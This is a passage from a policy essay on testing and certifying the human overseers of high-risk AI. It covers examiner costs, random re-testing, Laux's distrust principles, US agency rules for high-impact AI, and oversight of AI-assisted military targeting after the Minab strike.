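Whether a company can switch to a more lenient examiner matters more than who pays the examiner. Fees cover about 100 percent of the NRC's budget, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026). Even so, reactor owners can't switch to a more lenient examiner, whereas AI developers could under the FRONTIER Act.

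None of these arrangements requires anyone to measure what share of an AI system's errors an overseer catches. Certifiers also rarely answer for their own mistakes. Gujarat's auditors and the senior managers at UK banks are the clearest exceptions.

### Four tasks in one word

The word "certify" covers four tasks. Somebody has to set the standard, examine people against it, re-test a sample of those who passed, and withdraw certificates from people who no longer deserve them. Different bodies can do each one:

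| Task | Public authority | Other outside body | Employer or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | NRC, FAA, UK financial regulators | American Board of Radiology, IVOs | EU deployers and AI companies, in practice |
| Examine | NRC, for the first operating test | American Board of Radiology, Gujarat's auditors, IVOs | Plant owners, airlines, Boeing, UK banks, driverless vehicle companies |
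| Re-test a random sample | None routinely, though the NRC could | Engineering colleges in Gujarat | None |
| Withdraw approval | NRC, FAA, California DMV, state medical boards | American Board of Radiology | UK banks, hospitals |

Each task calls for different strengths. Whoever sets the standard decides how many missed errors the public must accept, so they should be accountable to the public. An examiner needs a lot of time and access to the system. A re-tester needs less time but must be independent of the examiner. Whoever withdraws a certificate needs legal power and a fair procedure.

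Employers do much of the examining because they have the time and access, but almost nobody re-tests the people they pass.

### Testing 50,000 overseers

Suppose a country has 50,000 overseers of high-risk AI, and testing each one takes four hours of an examiner's time. The overseer would spend much longer on the test, but software could show her the cases and count her answers. Testing everyone once a year would take 200,000 examiner hours. If an examiner can spend 1,500 hours a year on tests, the country would need about 133 examiners. Re-testing a random 5 percent would take 10,000 hours, or about seven examiners.

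The NRC's professional staff cost about $318 an hour. At that rate, testing everyone would cost about $64 million a year and the re-tests about $3.2 million. Neither figure includes writing new cases or hearing appeals.

A regulator that promises to check everyone may also fall behind. Dave and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 drug factories, 42 percent of those registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, were overdue for safety checks in 2024.

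Re-testing a small number of overseers can expose a careless employer. Suppose a large firm has wrongly passed 20 percent of its overseers. If a re-tester picks ten at random, the chance that all ten deserved to pass is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the re-tester has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one who didn't. With 30 overseers, that chance rises to 99.9 percent.

This assumes that the re-test is perfect, that the firm can't influence who takes it, that nobody's ability has changed since the original exam, and that the firm is big enough. A flat 5 percent sample would include ten people at a firm with 200 overseers but only one at a firm with 20, and re-testing one person would miss the problem four times out of five. If the 50,000 overseers worked at 1,000 firms with 50 each, re-testing ten at every firm would take about 27 examiners, which is a lot more than seven but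 still far fewer than 133.

Real tests aren't perfect, so one failure doesn't prove that a firm acted in bad faith. An overseer who catches 80 percent of errors has about a 9 percent chance of failing a 20-error test with a pass mark of 14. If ten such overseers from an honest firm take the test, the chance that at least one fails is about 60 percent. An overseer may also have been good enough when the firm tested her and then lost the skill, or an update may have changed the AI's errors.

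Counting failures makes more sense. Suppose the regulator re-tests 30 people at each firm and investigates any firm with seven or more failures. It would wrongly investigate the honest firm about 1 time in 100. If the 20 percent at the careless firm who don't deserve certification catch only 30 percent of errors and everyone else catches 80 percent, the regulator would investigate that firm about three times out of four.

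### Designing for distrust

Re-testing assumes that examiners will sometimes let people down. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) applies the same assumption to everyone who oversees AI. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections, courts and separate powers protect them if it behaves badly.

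Laux distinguishes overseers by when they act. A first-degree overseer, such as a loan officer who reviews each refusal, can change the outcome before there is a final decision. A second-degree overseer, such as an auditor who reads the logs, can only correct it afterwards. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and Laux proposes six principles to deal with this:

- Justification: institutions show that their overseers are competent, preferably with test results.
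- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so they don't come to depend on one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, in case one of them is corrupt or mistaken.
- Limited competence of institutions: oversight bodies check one another, and none gets too much power. ("Competence" here means legal authority.)
- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or sue.
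- Transparency: institutions publish how their oversight works and how well their overseers do in tests.

Laux concedes that some of these principles conflict. Rotation can make auditors more impartial, but it can also make them less expert because they must keep learning new systems. Rotation didn't stop many of Gujarat's auditors from filing false readings.

Collective decisions can make oversight worse. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether to override an AI's wrong output, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each recognises 70 percent of wrong outputs, the majority will catch about 78 percent, but if each recognises only 40 percent, the majority will catch about 35 percent. Voting is therefore a poor substitute for testing each reviewer.

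Laux also suggests that competition between oversight bodies could work, citing Airbus and Boeing, which developed rival approaches to cockpit automation. But an airline suffers if it buys a badly designed aircraft that crashes, whereas a company benefits from hiring a lenient auditor.

Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence. Justification helps competence most because it requires evidence, but Laux warns that the evidence can create false certainty when people disagree about what a fair decision is.

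### An AI driver's licence

Another proposal would require anyone who uses AI that counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act to hold an "AI driver's licence". An international body such as the ISO would write the requirements, independent organisations would teach the course and issue the licences, and governments would audit those organisations and punish violations. Companies supplying these systems would have to check that each user had a licence.

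Splitting up the work like this would spare each government from writing its own exam or hiring thousands of examiners. The scheme could also start quickly, because getting a licence would take only about five to twelve hours, mostly online.

However, the proposal is mainly meant to prevent misuse, and someone who wants to misuse AI can still pass an ethics exam. For overseers, it resembles a driving theory test with no road test. A single general licence, which might never expire, couldn't show that a referee would notice the errors of the particular tool she uses. At most, it could be a first step before a test on that tool.

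According to the proposal, people will choose the cheapest and most convenient licences, and this will speed up adoption. But those may be the licences with the easiest exams. Government audits would have to include re-tests of licence holders, because an organisation's paperwork could be perfect even if its exam were useless.

One critic objects to the whole idea, arguing that governments would use licences to keep out competitors and that an international body would give China and Russia a say over what software people may use. The first worry is more serious if a committee can put whatever it likes on the exam than if the exam measures how many errors people catch. National regulators could deal with the second by setting their own pass marks.

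### How the setting changes the answer

**Speed of harm.** A safety driver may have only seconds to prevent a death, and no later review can undo her mistake. She should have to pass a test before she starts work, and someone other than her employer should be able to take her off the road. A wrong benefits ruling usually causes harm over weeks, so the state could more reasonably let the agency examine its referees and rely on re-tests to find weak ones.

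**Reversibility.** Examining overseers before they start is less urgent if somebody can reverse their mistakes, but that helps only if someone discovers the mistake. A claimant who loses a benefits appeal at least knows the result and may be able to challenge it, while a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan may never find out that the AI made a mistake. The regulator should therefore look at how often people get wrong decisions reversed, not just whether they can appeal.

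**Number of overseers.** A regulator could hardly examine every office worker who checks an AI system, but some groups of overseers are tiny. Suppose the six companies in the White House Accord employ 300 people in total to respond to alerts about their most advanced models. Testing each person twice a year, at four hours per test, would take 2,400 hours. That is less than two full-time examiners work in a year, so cost is a weak argument against an outside exam for this group. It would be much harder to find two examiners who understand the models and don't depend on the companies.

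**Speed of change.** The NRC took an average of 148 days to hire someone in fiscal 2023, long enough for a tool updated monthly to change four or five times. If each update required even a one-hour test for all 50,000 overseers, an outside body would need 400 examiners. An internal team can prepare a short test before each release, and the outside body can then re-test some of the staff and check whether the company was right to call an update minor.

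A company or government may have good reasons to hide how a system fails, but secrecy leaves fewer people able to check an examiner's work. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a US process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, although many of its details remain confidential. In such cases the public can't judge the test itself, so it has to rely more on the independence of whoever sees the results.

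### When the government uses the AI

A regulator is usually independent of the companies it examines. This advantage shrinks or disappears when the government itself uses the AI, because the regulator and the deployer may have the same boss.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that human oversight of government algorithms works at all. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on such oversight and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because having a human in charge makes the algorithms seem safe. Agencies and the companies that sell the algorithms can then let front-line staff take the blame. Green also pointed out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*,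 2025).

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Certificates could worsen the problem Green describes if agencies used them to make a bad algorithm look respectable. But the tests behind the certificates could also supply the evidence Green wants. If only 15 of 100 experienced referees pass a fair test, the agency should consider whether the tool is too hard to oversee, rather than just sending the other 85 on another course.

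Green's first flaw may not apply everywhere. Laux notes that researchers still disagree about how strong these human biases are, and people checking default judgments with AI caught most of the AI's mistakes. Public approval could also delay useful tools, and an agency with dozens of them would need a way to decide which deserve a full review. Public approval suits a system that decides who gets benefits better than one that sorts emails.

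### US agencies' rules for high-impact AI

US federal agencies already have rules that resemble the first half of Green's proposal. A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, and give people a way to appeal.

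They must also train and assess the people who operate it, on the specific system they use. This goes further than the EU AI Act, which does not require deployers to assess their overseers. But the memorandum sets no pass mark, and each agency runs its own assessment. An independent reviewer must review the impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. The agency's chief AI officer, whose duties include promoting AI, can waive the requirements in some circumstances.

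Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance sections for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA's spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include an app that identifies people from photos agents take of them.

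Agencies can also avoid the rules by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. Those decisions may have been right, since both systems sound like fairly ordinary office software. But each agency saved itself the work of complying by making the decision it did.

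The definition of high-impact AI leaves room for this. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management said AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That argument is much stronger if hiring staff exercise their own judgement. If they accept nearly every planted error in a test, the AI's output is in practice the principal basis for the decision, whatever the agency calls it. An agency should therefore have to test its overseers before it can cite their involvement as a reason the rules don't apply.

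Some agencies may not have enough people to oversee AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and resources, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Rojas would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges and constant network monitoring. That may be sensible for routine IT work, and it is at least more honest than assigning an overseer who has no time to check the AI's work. It would be much riskier for decisions about who gets food aid.

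### Military targeting

The memorandum exempts national security systems, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. AI that helps the armed forces choose targets probably falls under this exemption, although its errors can kill people within hours and nobody can reverse them.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US missiles hit a school in Minab and killed at least 123 children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's AI targeting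 system, had recommended the site. Outlook India reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have been able to recognise the mistake. An examiner could test this ability by mixing old targets with ones that recent images show to be schools or clinics, and recording whether analysts check how old the intelligence is. But a good score wouldn't help an analyst who had no recent images or no time to look at them.

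Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which may have left very little time to check each one. If checking one target properly takes two hours, checking 1,000 in a day would require about 167 analysts on 12-hour shifts. A commander with 40 analysts would have to check fewer targets or check them badly, even if every analyst were certified.

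US Central Command has since tightened its own targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The AI checks could catch mistakes that tired analysts miss, but they would do little good if the second AI relied on the same outdated information. Somebody would also have to oversee that AI.

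Outsiders have struggled to find out what happened. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. It hadn't released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission is independent of the Pentagon, but it presumably couldn't see what was on the analysts' screens.

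Researchers can also study the results of many strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, with no evidence that the AI reduced harm. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the findings make it harder for the military to ask for trust on the grounds that AI makes strikes safer.

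### Who could be independent of the government

Adding another office under the president wouldn't help much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025 and ten executive-branch oversight and advisory groups. Nevada has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the Governor's Technology Office and the employment agency presumably both answer to the governor.

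Inspectors general are somewhat more independent, although a president can remove them. They work inside a department but report to Congress as well as to the department's head, and the Transportation Department's inspector general has repeatedly criticised the FAA. Courts are more independent still, but they usually act only after somebody sues, and the family of a person killed in a secret operation may never see the evidence they need.

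GAO is probably the best candidate at the federal level, because it works for Congress rather than the president. It has already reviewed federal purchases of AI at lawmakers' request. It can't order an agency to stop using a system, but Congress can refuse to fund it.

Congress could have GAO re-test a random sample of targeting analysts on old cases with known answers. GAO would need examiners with security clearances and military experience. It might have to borrow some from the armed forces, and those examiners would be less independent. GAO could give the detailed results to the congressional committees that fund the system and publish only the pass rates. A commander would still decide who works on targeting, but would have to explain to those committees why an analyst who had failed was approving strikes. Nevada's legislature could have its own auditors re-test the appeals referees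 in the same way, with far less secrecy.

This would work only if the legislature wanted to know the answer. A Congress whose majority supported the president and the war might never order the re-tests or might ignore the results.
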